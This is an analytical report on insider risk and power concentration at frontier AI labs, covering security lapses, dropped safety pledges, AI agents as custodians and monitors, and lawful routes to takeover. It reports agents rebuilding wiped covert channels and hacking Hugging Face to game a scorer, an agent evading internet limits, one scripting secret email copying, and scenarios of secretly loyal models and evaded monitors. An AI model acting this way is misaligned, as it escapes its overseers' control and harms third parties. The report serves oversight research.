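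Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the isolated environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and the company did not always check whether the changes had created weaknesses.

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some directors after a hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide Slack channels. If so, every employee could read details about its most important model.

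Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show that this protection is working. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains no model weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

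Most of the critics are anonymous, and some describe practices that OpenAI says it has changed. But an outside security firm, Hacktron AI, says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings. Stricter need-to-know rules would have limited what an intruder could see with a stolen account, just as they limit what a disloyal employee can see.

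There is better evidence that controls were weak than that the race caused the weakness. Another possible cause is a culture of openness. AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work openly, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture because it attracts staff and helps produce new ideas. Rapid hiring may also have contributed. Aviv Nahum, whose startup sells software for detecting insider risks, questioned in the *Journal*'s report whether AI companies' ability to manage those risks is growing as fast as their workforces.

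### Anthropic's dropped pledge

The race's influence is easier to see at Anthropic, because the company gave competition as its reason for dropping a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models. From 2023, the policy included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

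According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification for dropping Anthropic's promise to pause was a collective action problem, in which the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does and a company that slows down alone will fall behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's warning that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

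*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had said explicitly that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. This weakens the charge of a broken promise, but it also means the pledge was never a firm limit, because the company could withdraw it when keeping it became burdensome.

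Anthropic's reasoning has some force for theft, but less for misuse by a laboratory's own leaders. If four laboratories each have a 5 percent yearly chance of losing their weights, making one perfectly secure would lower the yearly chance of at least one theft only from about 19 percent to about 14 percent. But a rule that stops one chief executive from misusing a model protects people from that misuse even if rival laboratories have no such rule.

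Dropping the pledge removed the penalty Anthropic had set itself for failing to put adequate protections in place. It does not show that the company weakened any particular insider control, because the pledge was about when to stop.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, which is the best evidence that a racing company will sometimes accept a costly delay. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks in July, after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed.

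In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for greater caution. OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems. The run resumed on 28 August.

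In September, OpenAI paused more of its work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

OpenAI also moved staff to security work. Its *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that brought together more than 250 people from security, product and research teams to look for weaknesses in hundreds of systems. One Reuters source said Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure. The two efforts may overlap.

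Most of these steps followed an incident. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman concedes that the Hugging Face attack showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities. By then the harm no longer fell only on others, because the attack had led state, local and federal officials to scrutinize OpenAI. The July pause is a partial exception, since the company acted on failures it had found through its own use of the model. Astra's hacking ability was also a warning of future harm. OpenAI can evidently act on its own findings, but an executive who covertly misused a model would not create the public scandal that preceded the company's largest changes.

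The steps mainly address AI systems that exceed their permissions and outsiders who might break in, rather than human insiders. Tighter network limits would also make it harder for an engineer to send files out, and narrower permissions would reduce what that engineer could reach. Neither would do much to restrict a chief executive who can approve his own exceptions.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

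On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-size audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Amazon listed that model of recorder for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026).

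Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of planting it. He has pleaded not guilty.

OpenAI's security team did much of the early investigation and concluded that the recorder had been in place for about two days. Alfozan was not authorized to use the room. It had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed him nearby on several dates. He had allegedly asked a workplace software tool where the company's leaders held their meetings. OpenAI says it used AI to identify him.

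The team then put a camera in the room. According to the complaint, the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that security staff opened a bag he had left in another room that day and found a similar recorder. The company recovered no files from the first device, whose contents were encrypted. The company said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

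Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* says he was due to fly to Riyadh three days later on a one-way ticket. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him to join an AI venture there, and that he had agreed to leave once his OpenAI shares vested.

Investigators then found much more than the company had. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that Alfozan's computer allegedly held hundreds of audio files and AI-generated transcripts, sorted by date. Prosecutors say he appears to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox. Dozens of the recordings captured OpenAI meetings or conversations throughout September. If that is right, OpenAI found one recorder within about two days but missed weeks of earlier recording.

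Alfozan's lawyers dispute the suggestion of espionage. They say the allegations are out of character, he had booked the trip beforehand, and he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. The 27 October indictment accuses him only of intercepting oral communications (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). In November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November, however, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer.

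The judge at that hearing ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. David Rizk, one of Alfozan's lawyers, predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

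Whatever the verdict, the investigation shows the limits of a company's powers. OpenAI could watch its building, read its logs and set a trap, but it could not arrest a departing employee or search his personal computer on its own authority. A company can ask a civil court to order a search, as xAI did in Xuechen Li's case, but that might have taken longer than the three days before Alfozan's flight. Government clearance investigators would have asked about his foreign contacts when he was hired, although having such contacts does not make someone disloyal.

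The case is weak evidence that a laboratory would investigate its own leaders as thoroughly. OpenAI's executives were the alleged targets of the recording, so they had a strong reason to help find whoever was responsible. The methods that worked, such as cameras and building searches, also did not slow research.

### Banks under supervision

Banks also compete hard and cut controls. TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to crimes related to money laundering. For years, its managers had tried to keep compliance spending flat while the business grew, and its automated system did not monitor about 92 percent of its transaction volume. One launderer moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards for their help.

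This neglect resembles what OpenAI's critics describe, but TD had regulators who could punish the bank. TD paid about $3 billion in penalties and accepted an outside monitor. The federal agency that supervises national banks also capped the total assets of TD's American retail business. The Federal Reserve had imposed a similar cap on Wells Fargo in 2018, after the scandal over unauthorized accounts, and did not lift it until 2025.

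A cap on growth can hurt a company in a race more than a fine would, because its rivals keep growing. A supervisor could penalize a laboratory in a similar way by limiting the computing power it may use for training. A laboratory that neglected security to get ahead would then risk falling behind, so competition would give it a reason to keep its controls.

Bank supervision often works slowly. TD Bank's failures lasted for years before the authorities punished them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. A laboratory's supervisors would need to act faster, since new models can change within months what an insider can do.

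The banks' experience suggests that private ownership gives companies a motive to cut controls, but that they can sustain the cuts for long mainly when supervision is weak or absent. Public ownership would not remove the motive. The NSA has no shareholders, yet it was still working on a two-person rule for its system administrators after Snowden had copied its files. A national AI project racing China would have its own reasons to skip time-consuming approvals.

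An American supervisor could put every laboratory in the country under the same rules, which would remove much of the disadvantage Anthropic feared. It could not bind Chinese laboratories, so some of the pressure would remain. The Trump administration has rejected calls for regulation, saying it would hamper economic growth and competition, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Private ownership matters more when the insider is the chief executive. A bank manager who takes customers' money has plainly committed a crime, but a chief executive who uses his laboratory's own model in private may not have. Supervisors could make every laboratory pay for logs and second approvals, but they would also need a law limiting what a company's leaders may do with its model.

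## What happens to the controls when AI replaces the human custodians

A second approval restrains a chief executive only if the approver might refuse. The older controls all rely on this, although few of the written rules mention it. A settlement clerk can hold up a payment while she asks about it, and a crypto officer can decline to travel to a ceremony. Anyone who finds an order disturbing can also tell someone outside the organization.

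Refusing an order can matter even when someone else carries it out. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox. But the refusals helped turn the dismissal into a national scandal, and within two weeks the administration had appointed a new special prosecutor. Forethought cites this episode, along with soldiers who refused to join coups, as evidence that people's reluctance to follow unethical orders has been a crucial check on power.

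### A workforce that does not refuse

Leaders who depend on people have to keep those people willing to cooperate. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that someone trying to seize power normally needs a justification that supporters can accept, which limits how openly they can act. He gave the example of Ghana, where a military government handed power back after widespread dissatisfaction. A leader with capable enough AI could replace the people who stopped cooperating.

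Forethought describes how a laboratory might build such a workforce without anyone planning a coup. The laboratory develops an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would make it less productive. The chief executive later tells the system to give the next model a secret loyalty, and the system does so if no law clearly forbids it.

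The engineers in this story fail to get their rule adopted, and then they lose the jobs in which they could have refused the order themselves. Fewer people would also know what the company's best models can do, because human researchers need access to a model only while they are using it in their work.

Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms, especially in government and the military, so it does not expect them to obey leaders blindly by default. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and a crisis could reduce scrutiny. The argument also depends on AI that can replace nearly everyone whose help a leader needs, because even if only ten engineers are still needed, any of them could disclose what the leader is doing.

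### How far the replacement has gone

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how laboratories are giving AI research work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI, so their call for more independent checks could bring Apollo business. They divide this handoff into three stages.

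| Stage | Work that passes to AI | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing code, preparing training data, running experiments | Nearly complete |
| Review | Checking agents' work and watching for harmful behavior | AI does most of it, and people read selected cases |
| Decision | Choosing research directions and approving training runs or releases | People still make the major decisions |

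Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. These figures measure the quantity of work, which is weak evidence of its importance.

A better measure is how much direction the AI needs. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Claude either led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, so a person still closely directed roughly two-thirds of the total. Anthropic said none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

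The companies chose these measures and reported the results themselves. METR, however, sent people into Anthropic between August and October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But Pistillo and colleagues note that the published assessment left out most of the decisive evidence.

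Laboratories have a strong reason to remove the remaining human approvals. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. If nothing else slowed them down, removing the wait would make those sessions five times as fast. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, each remaining approval causes a larger share of the delay, so a company racing its competitors will find each one harder to justify.

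### How much people see

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems reads transcripts of what AI agents have done and flags about 100,000 a week. Other AI systems sort through the flagged transcripts, and people see about 50 of them.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate the total number of transcripts from the rate of flagging. The monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read 0.00005 to 0.0001 percent of them. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's reports imply that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of agents' coding sessions go forward for review, which is a larger but still very small share.

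No laboratory could employ enough people to read every transcript. If each took ten minutes, reading 50 million a week would take about 208,000 full-time staff. Reading only the 100,000 flagged ones would take about 420, which would be expensive but affordable for a company as rich as Anthropic.

The tiny percentage makes human oversight look weaker than it is. The 50 cases are those the system ranks as most serious, so they are much more useful than 50 random ones. The percentage also leaves out the output that employees see while directing the agents' work.

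The larger weakness is that AI selects which flagged cases people review. A secretly loyal model that sorted the flags, or an employee who controlled the sorting system, could leave out the case that mattered while still sending reviewers their 50 cases that week. The monitors may also be better at detecting an agent that disobeys its instructions than one that carries out a bad order from an executive.

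People can also be too slow. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A serious incident could produce thousands of flags at once. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to get through 5,000, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

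Nobody has publicly tested how well these human reviewers catch what AI misses. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting faults in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration already runs a similar test at airports, adding images of fictitious weapons to X-ray screens to see whether its officers spot them.

The person who makes the final decision may also simply approve what the AI recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic in which, 86 percent of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. That figure would be less worrying if most of them would have chosen the same option without help. Still, a laboratory could have a person sign off on every major decision without that person having much influence over it. Anthropic has said it is considering which decisions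 should require human approval, but had not named them by November.

### AI as an insider

An AI agent that writes code, reads company documents and starts training runs has the kind of access that makes an employee an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies should treat such systems as insiders. US definitions of insider risk already include people who cause harm by accident, so an AI system can qualify whether or not it has intentions. But most of the rules define an insider as a person or as "personnel", which may leave AI outside the programs meant to catch insiders.

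The memorandum recommends adapting the controls used for people. Agencies would test a model in its intended job, monitor it continuously, and withdraw its access if it showed listed warning signs. Nuclear forces similarly keep evaluating staff after hiring them. Much of the memorandum's evidence of sabotage and deception comes from tests designed to provoke bad behavior, and it acknowledges that a model may behave differently in ordinary use.

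The memorandum goes too far when it calls AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from human staff. Investigators can examine a person's debts and foreign contacts, but a model has neither. On the other hand, a laboratory can put the same model through thousands of staged situations before giving it access, which no agency could do with an employee.

Some failures have no motive that an investigator could look for. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behavior came from safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

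### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI insiders acting together began inside OpenAI, which was training and testing agents in isolated environments between May and July 2026. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* recounts that the agents found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI wiped their channels between training and testing, but training had reinforced the behavior, and the agents rebuilt the channels.

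The test gave the agents hacking problems, 30 to 40 percent of which were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to cheat. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and mark them down for cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the scoring worked. No such scorer existed. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.

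Social Europe puts the number of attackers at around 1,200. METR, which investigated the incident, counted about 700 attackers among the roughly 1,200 that were communicating.

War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes agents that accepted the end of their own runs to gather information for the others. It warns against reading loyalty or fear into this, since the agents were trying to get a good score. Social Europe goes further and calls the attack obedience rather than rebellion, because the agents were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them.

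This explanation is only partly reassuring. A human conspiracy usually needs a recruiter, and each new member might report it. The agents needed only a shared task and a way to communicate. Several agents assigned to check one another could therefore provide no more protection than one if the laboratory failed to stop them from communicating. A leader who chose the task could also benefit from agents that break rules to complete it.

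The attack is weaker evidence about agents that serve as custodians. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the agents involved, so they were more likely to hack than an agent that approves access to model weights would be.

Some agents refused to take part, and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", but their refusals did not stop the attack. The refusals evidently did not alert OpenAI in time either, since according to Social Europe the company uncovered the whole sequence only after more than two months, and largely by accident. Richardson's resignation in 1973 mattered because the whole country heard about it, and an agent's refusal cannot have that effect if nobody reads the transcript.

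### Two copies of one model

Suppose a laboratory replaces both people in a two-person rule with copies of the same model. The copies have the same weights and training, so if the model has a secret loyalty, both copies have it. The second copy then adds none of the protection against that loyalty that a second, independent person would.

Copies of a model can still catch some of each other's mistakes. They do not always give the same answer, and a copy that sees code for the first time may notice an error that the copy that wrote it missed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on its website.

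Three reviewers who each independently caught a third of the bugs would together catch about 70 percent. Three copies of Claude would probably do worse, because they would tend to miss the same bugs. These bugs were also accidental, whereas an insider who wanted to hide a flaw could try different versions of it on a copy of the reviewer until one got through.

Giving the copies different jobs does not solve the problem. Forethought points out that a laboratory might adapt one model in many ways and still have a workforce that shares the original model's loyalty. Separately trained models could also share a loyalty if the same secretly loyal AI researchers had designed them all.

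A laboratory could keep its AI custodians independent of each other, as the Air Force does with the members of its two-person teams, by recording which model each custodian comes from, what data it was trained on and who can change it. Two custodians that match on all three would count as one for any action that needs two approvals.

### Models from different developers

A laboratory could pair its own model with one from another company. A chief executive who had corrupted his own model would then also have to corrupt the other company's or persuade its leaders to help him.

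The two models would still have a lot in common. Developers train on much of the same public text, so someone who planted poisoned documents on the web might affect both. They also use similar methods, which can produce similar faults. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorized actions in a British safety evaluation. This shows that changing the supplier may not remove a common fault, though it does not mean that the two models would share a secret loyalty.

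A laboratory could run another developer's openly available model on its own machines to avoid sending its research to a rival. That model would probably be less capable than the laboratory's best one and might not be able to interpret all the material it was given. The laboratory's staff could also alter it without detection unless someone outside their control checked its digital fingerprint.

Another way to combine different kinds of custodian is to keep a person in each pair. A human and an AI are unlikely to share the same hidden loyalty unless the same leader controls both. But the person would be slow and might rely on the AI's advice, so this arrangement is most useful for a small number of serious decisions, such as releasing a model or switching off its monitors.

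### The case for AI custodians

AI could also make some insider controls much stronger, because AI monitors come much closer than human guards to watching everything. Mint reports that a monitor checks every agent action on Anthropic's main platform before the agent can carry it out. In August, the monitor examined more than a billion decisions, far more than any human team could, and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000.

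Coverage elsewhere is less complete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, says only about half of the text that agents processed reached one of the company's monitors, and that there were simple ways to turn monitoring off. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the system early in the year and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Both accounts may be right, because they seem to describe different monitors and Mint's figure covers only one platform.

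An AI custodian also has no use for a bribe, no debts or relatives that a foreign spy could exploit, and no need to keep its job. Unlike the submissive staff in Kastner's story, a model could be trained to treat a chief executive's request like anyone else's, and the laboratory could then test it with thousands of fake requests in his name. The results may be too optimistic, since models increasingly recognize tests and change their behavior.

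Laboratories could build AI systems that refuse certain requests no matter who makes them. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, and that those doing AI research refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty. Every copy of a model would follow the same rule, so if all the approvers were copies of one model, a chief executive could not look for a more compliant one, as he can among human employees.

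An insider can ask the model many times. If it wrongly approves one request in a thousand, and each attempt is independent, a thousand attempts give him a 63 percent chance of success. A human approver would remember the earlier requests and become suspicious, but an AI approver needs a record that connects them and someone to alert when they accumulate.

Refusing to help may also not be enough. Davidson pointed out in the AXRP interview that a coup might succeed if 10 percent of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to its leader and the other 90 percent did nothing. An AI custodian at a laboratory would therefore need a way to raise the alarm. Yet the memorandum on AI insiders lists whistleblowing among the harmful things a model might do, because a model that secretly sends information out may be leaking classified material. A laboratory could resolve this by giving the model an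 approved channel to people who do not report to the chief executive, because a chief executive who controlled the channel would receive the warning himself.

### Who can change the refusals

A laboratory decides what its model refuses and can later retrain it to follow different rules. A leader who wants an employee to drop a moral objection has to persuade, threaten or replace her, and if he replaces her, she can go to a journalist. A retrained model has no memory of its earlier refusals, and the laboratory can keep the old version switched off.

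The chief executive may not need to change the rules. Access to a helpful-only model could be enough for his project. He could also lie to a model that would otherwise refuse. Forethought notes that AI systems usually know less than people about the situation they are in, which makes them easier to fool. For example, a model told that the board has approved a secret project may see only the documents someone gives it, whereas an employee could ask a director.

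A model's refusals are only as secure as the process for changing them. If one executive can approve a new specification, he can remove any rule that gets in his way. If the change needs several approvals, leaves a permanent record and becomes public, he would at least have to explain the change. The same protection would have to cover every version of the model he could use, including the helpful-only one.

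Governments may want to change the rules too, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. A law could stop a chief executive from removing one of the AI's refusals, but the officials who enforced it might demand exceptions for themselves.

Strict refusals also carry a risk, because a model that rejects orders from its company's leaders could misunderstand the law and reject a legitimate order to stop work or accept a correction. Laboratories might reduce this risk by allowing the model to decline to help with an act but never to resist being switched off or retrained. That makes the model safer when it is wrong, but it also lets whoever can order the retraining override the model's refusals.

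Forethought thinks even powerful leaders have reason to accept limits, since none of them can be sure who will control the most capable AI. As a precedent for self-restraint, it mentions the American custom, dating from George Washington, that presidents did not serve a third term. The custom lasted until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, and a constitutional amendment made the limit binding in 1951. Where a laboratory's own leaders can rewrite the rules about what its AI will refuse, those rules are still only a custom.

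Even a binding rule that models must refuse unlawful orders would leave a gap. The models would still carry out lawful orders, and a leader may be able to gain a great deal of power without breaking the law.

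## Whether rules can catch power that is gained gradually and lawfully

Insider controls work best against acts that clearly break a rule, such as an unauthorized launch or a forged trade, because a guard can identify when the violation happened. A chief executive who gains power through permitted steps may never break a rule. He might take steps that companies also take for ordinary reasons, such as keeping the best model inside the company, giving more computing power to a project he favors, revising the model specification, promoting allies and advising the president.

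| Step | Ordinary reason | What a leader could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving the best model for internal use | It may be dangerous, and rivals could learn from it | Abilities that nobody outside has |
| Directing computing power to a favored project | The project looks promising | More copies of the model working toward his aims |
| Revising the model specification | The old text left some conflicts unresolved | A model that sides with him when instructions conflict |
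| Placing allies in senior jobs | He trusts their judgment | Approvers who are less likely to refuse |
| Advising officials | They need expert help | Influence over the rules for his company and its rivals |

Forethought notes that no sharp line separates some misuse of AI from legal activities such as lobbying, so a monitor that checks one session at a time may miss the misuse. It recommends that laboratories also review patterns of use over many sessions, using information about each user's job.

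### The later years of Kastner's scenario

In Kastner's scenario, by early 2028 the chief executive has a secretly loyal model and his company leads its American rivals by three to six months. The company's oversight committee, which the model influences, lobbies the government to put all the country's computing power into one project, arguing that this will protect the lead over China. The president agrees and uses the Defense Production Act to give the company its rivals' computing power. Officials might present this as an equal partnership.

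A politician close to the chief executive then wins the 2028 election and names him a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to himself, until the president has only formal authority.

Lobbying for a single national project, supporting a candidate and accepting an advisory post are all legal. The scenario compares the post to Elon Musk's role at the start of Donald Trump's second term. Someone worried about China could support the project in good faith without knowing whom it would help.

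But the chief executive's model also helps him covertly by sabotaging his rivals, promoting flattering stories about him on social media and hiding backdoors in military software. The story is therefore weak evidence that lawful steps alone would be enough.

The AI Futures Project thinks a takeover could happen without secret loyalties. A few people with exclusive access to the most powerful models, or to the chips that run them, could use that access to extend their advantage. A chief executive could also edit the internal specification so that conflicts between instructions are resolved in his favor, and publish only a summary that omits the change. Employees who noticed might be loyal to him or feel powerless to object.

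### Growth that outsiders cannot see

Stix and colleagues describe how a similar accumulation could begin without any plan to seize power. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model, use it first for company business, and slowly move on to personal aims. Stix and colleagues call this "benign mission creep". A government could also come to depend on the company. If officials found the internal model's advice better than their own staff's, they might consult it more and more, and real decisions would move to the company without anyone seizing power.

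Outsiders can usually tell that a laboratory is expanding by the chips it buys and the data centers it builds. They might miss an advance that came entirely from better software. Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and imagine an internal model that raises this to nine times. The company would then make a year's normal progress in six months. After a full year, it would get three times as much from the same chips as outsiders would expect.

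Nobody has shown that AI can speed up research this much, and METR found in its 2026 assessment of Anthropic that AI could not yet make the most important contributions on its own. Laboratories also earn their money by selling access to good models, which gives them a reason not to keep those models to themselves. Stix and colleagues expect that reason to weaken as internal use becomes more valuable than sales.

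### The safety case for restricted release

The two best-known decisions of 2026 to hold back a model's abilities had a serious safety reason. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and withheld it from the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. The company gave early access to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other launch partners, plus more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. It later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

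OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the model built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the computer's browser opened a single file. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then give more defenders access. In November, it offered another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few approved customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

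The reasoning is that defenders who get such a model first can fix flaws before attackers find them. Attackers use capable models when they can get them. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite researchers who said hackers had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against organizations in 14 countries.

### The concentration that restricted release creates

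Restricted release also lets a company decide who may use the best tools to defend themselves. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the first testers of Astra's full cyber functions included the US government, but that OpenAI declined to name the organizations. OpenAI also regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial interest in a list of testers that outsiders cannot inspect.

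Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier. Leicht, in *Cut off*, worries that a restriction prompted by a real danger could set a precedent and become the general rule, because the US government has started to see staged access as good for national security and the national interest.

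Strict limits can hurt defenders too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that other defenders have also had trouble with refusals. In August, OpenAI responded with a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders it had vetted. That helped the defenders it approved, but it also gave OpenAI control over another list of who gets access.

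The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions gain little time. It cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are only six to nine months behind the frontier, and recommends putting the effort into repairing software instead. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

Events since June have made the estimate less reliable for hacking. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI released models with weaker offensive abilities after China's government proposed an export ban, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest model. If open models fall further behind in hacking, restricted access will give defenders more time, but it will also prolong the advantage of the companies that control access.

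Governments can take over decisions about who gets access to a model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Three days later, Amazon told the White House about a way around the safeguards. The administration placed both models under export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew the models because the rule was too complex to follow. The Stimson Center points out that this happened after the company's public dispute with the government over military use, which raised the suspicion that officials were using a safety measure to discipline the company.

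Despite its worries about exclusive access, Forethought recommends giving powerful cyber abilities to defenders first, with several parties monitoring their use. It also wants laboratories to share AI's strategic abilities much more widely, ideally with the public.

By this standard, Mythos, which roughly 200 organizations can use, is much safer than a model that only a chief executive can use. The organizations know what it can do and could warn others. But they cannot see how Anthropic's own leaders use it, and restricting customers does not restrain those leaders.

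### How lawful steps add up in politics

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups have since become less common. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argues that a slower method, which she calls executive aggrandizement, has become more common. An elected leader weakens the checks on his power one by one, through legal channels such as legislation, court decisions and referendums. Opponents find it hard to organize because no single step plainly ends democracy.

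Hungary is a well-known example. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party and its ally won about 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution on their own. They enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats. They also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which opened many senior posts.

The European Union's highest court ruled in November 2012 that the lower retirement age for judges broke EU law on age discrimination. By then, many of the judges had left. The court treated the change as an employment matter, because that was the area of law available to it, and did not address the larger pattern. Kim Lane Scheppele, a legal scholar, calls the result a "Frankenstate" because it combines rules that may each work well enough in some healthy democracy.

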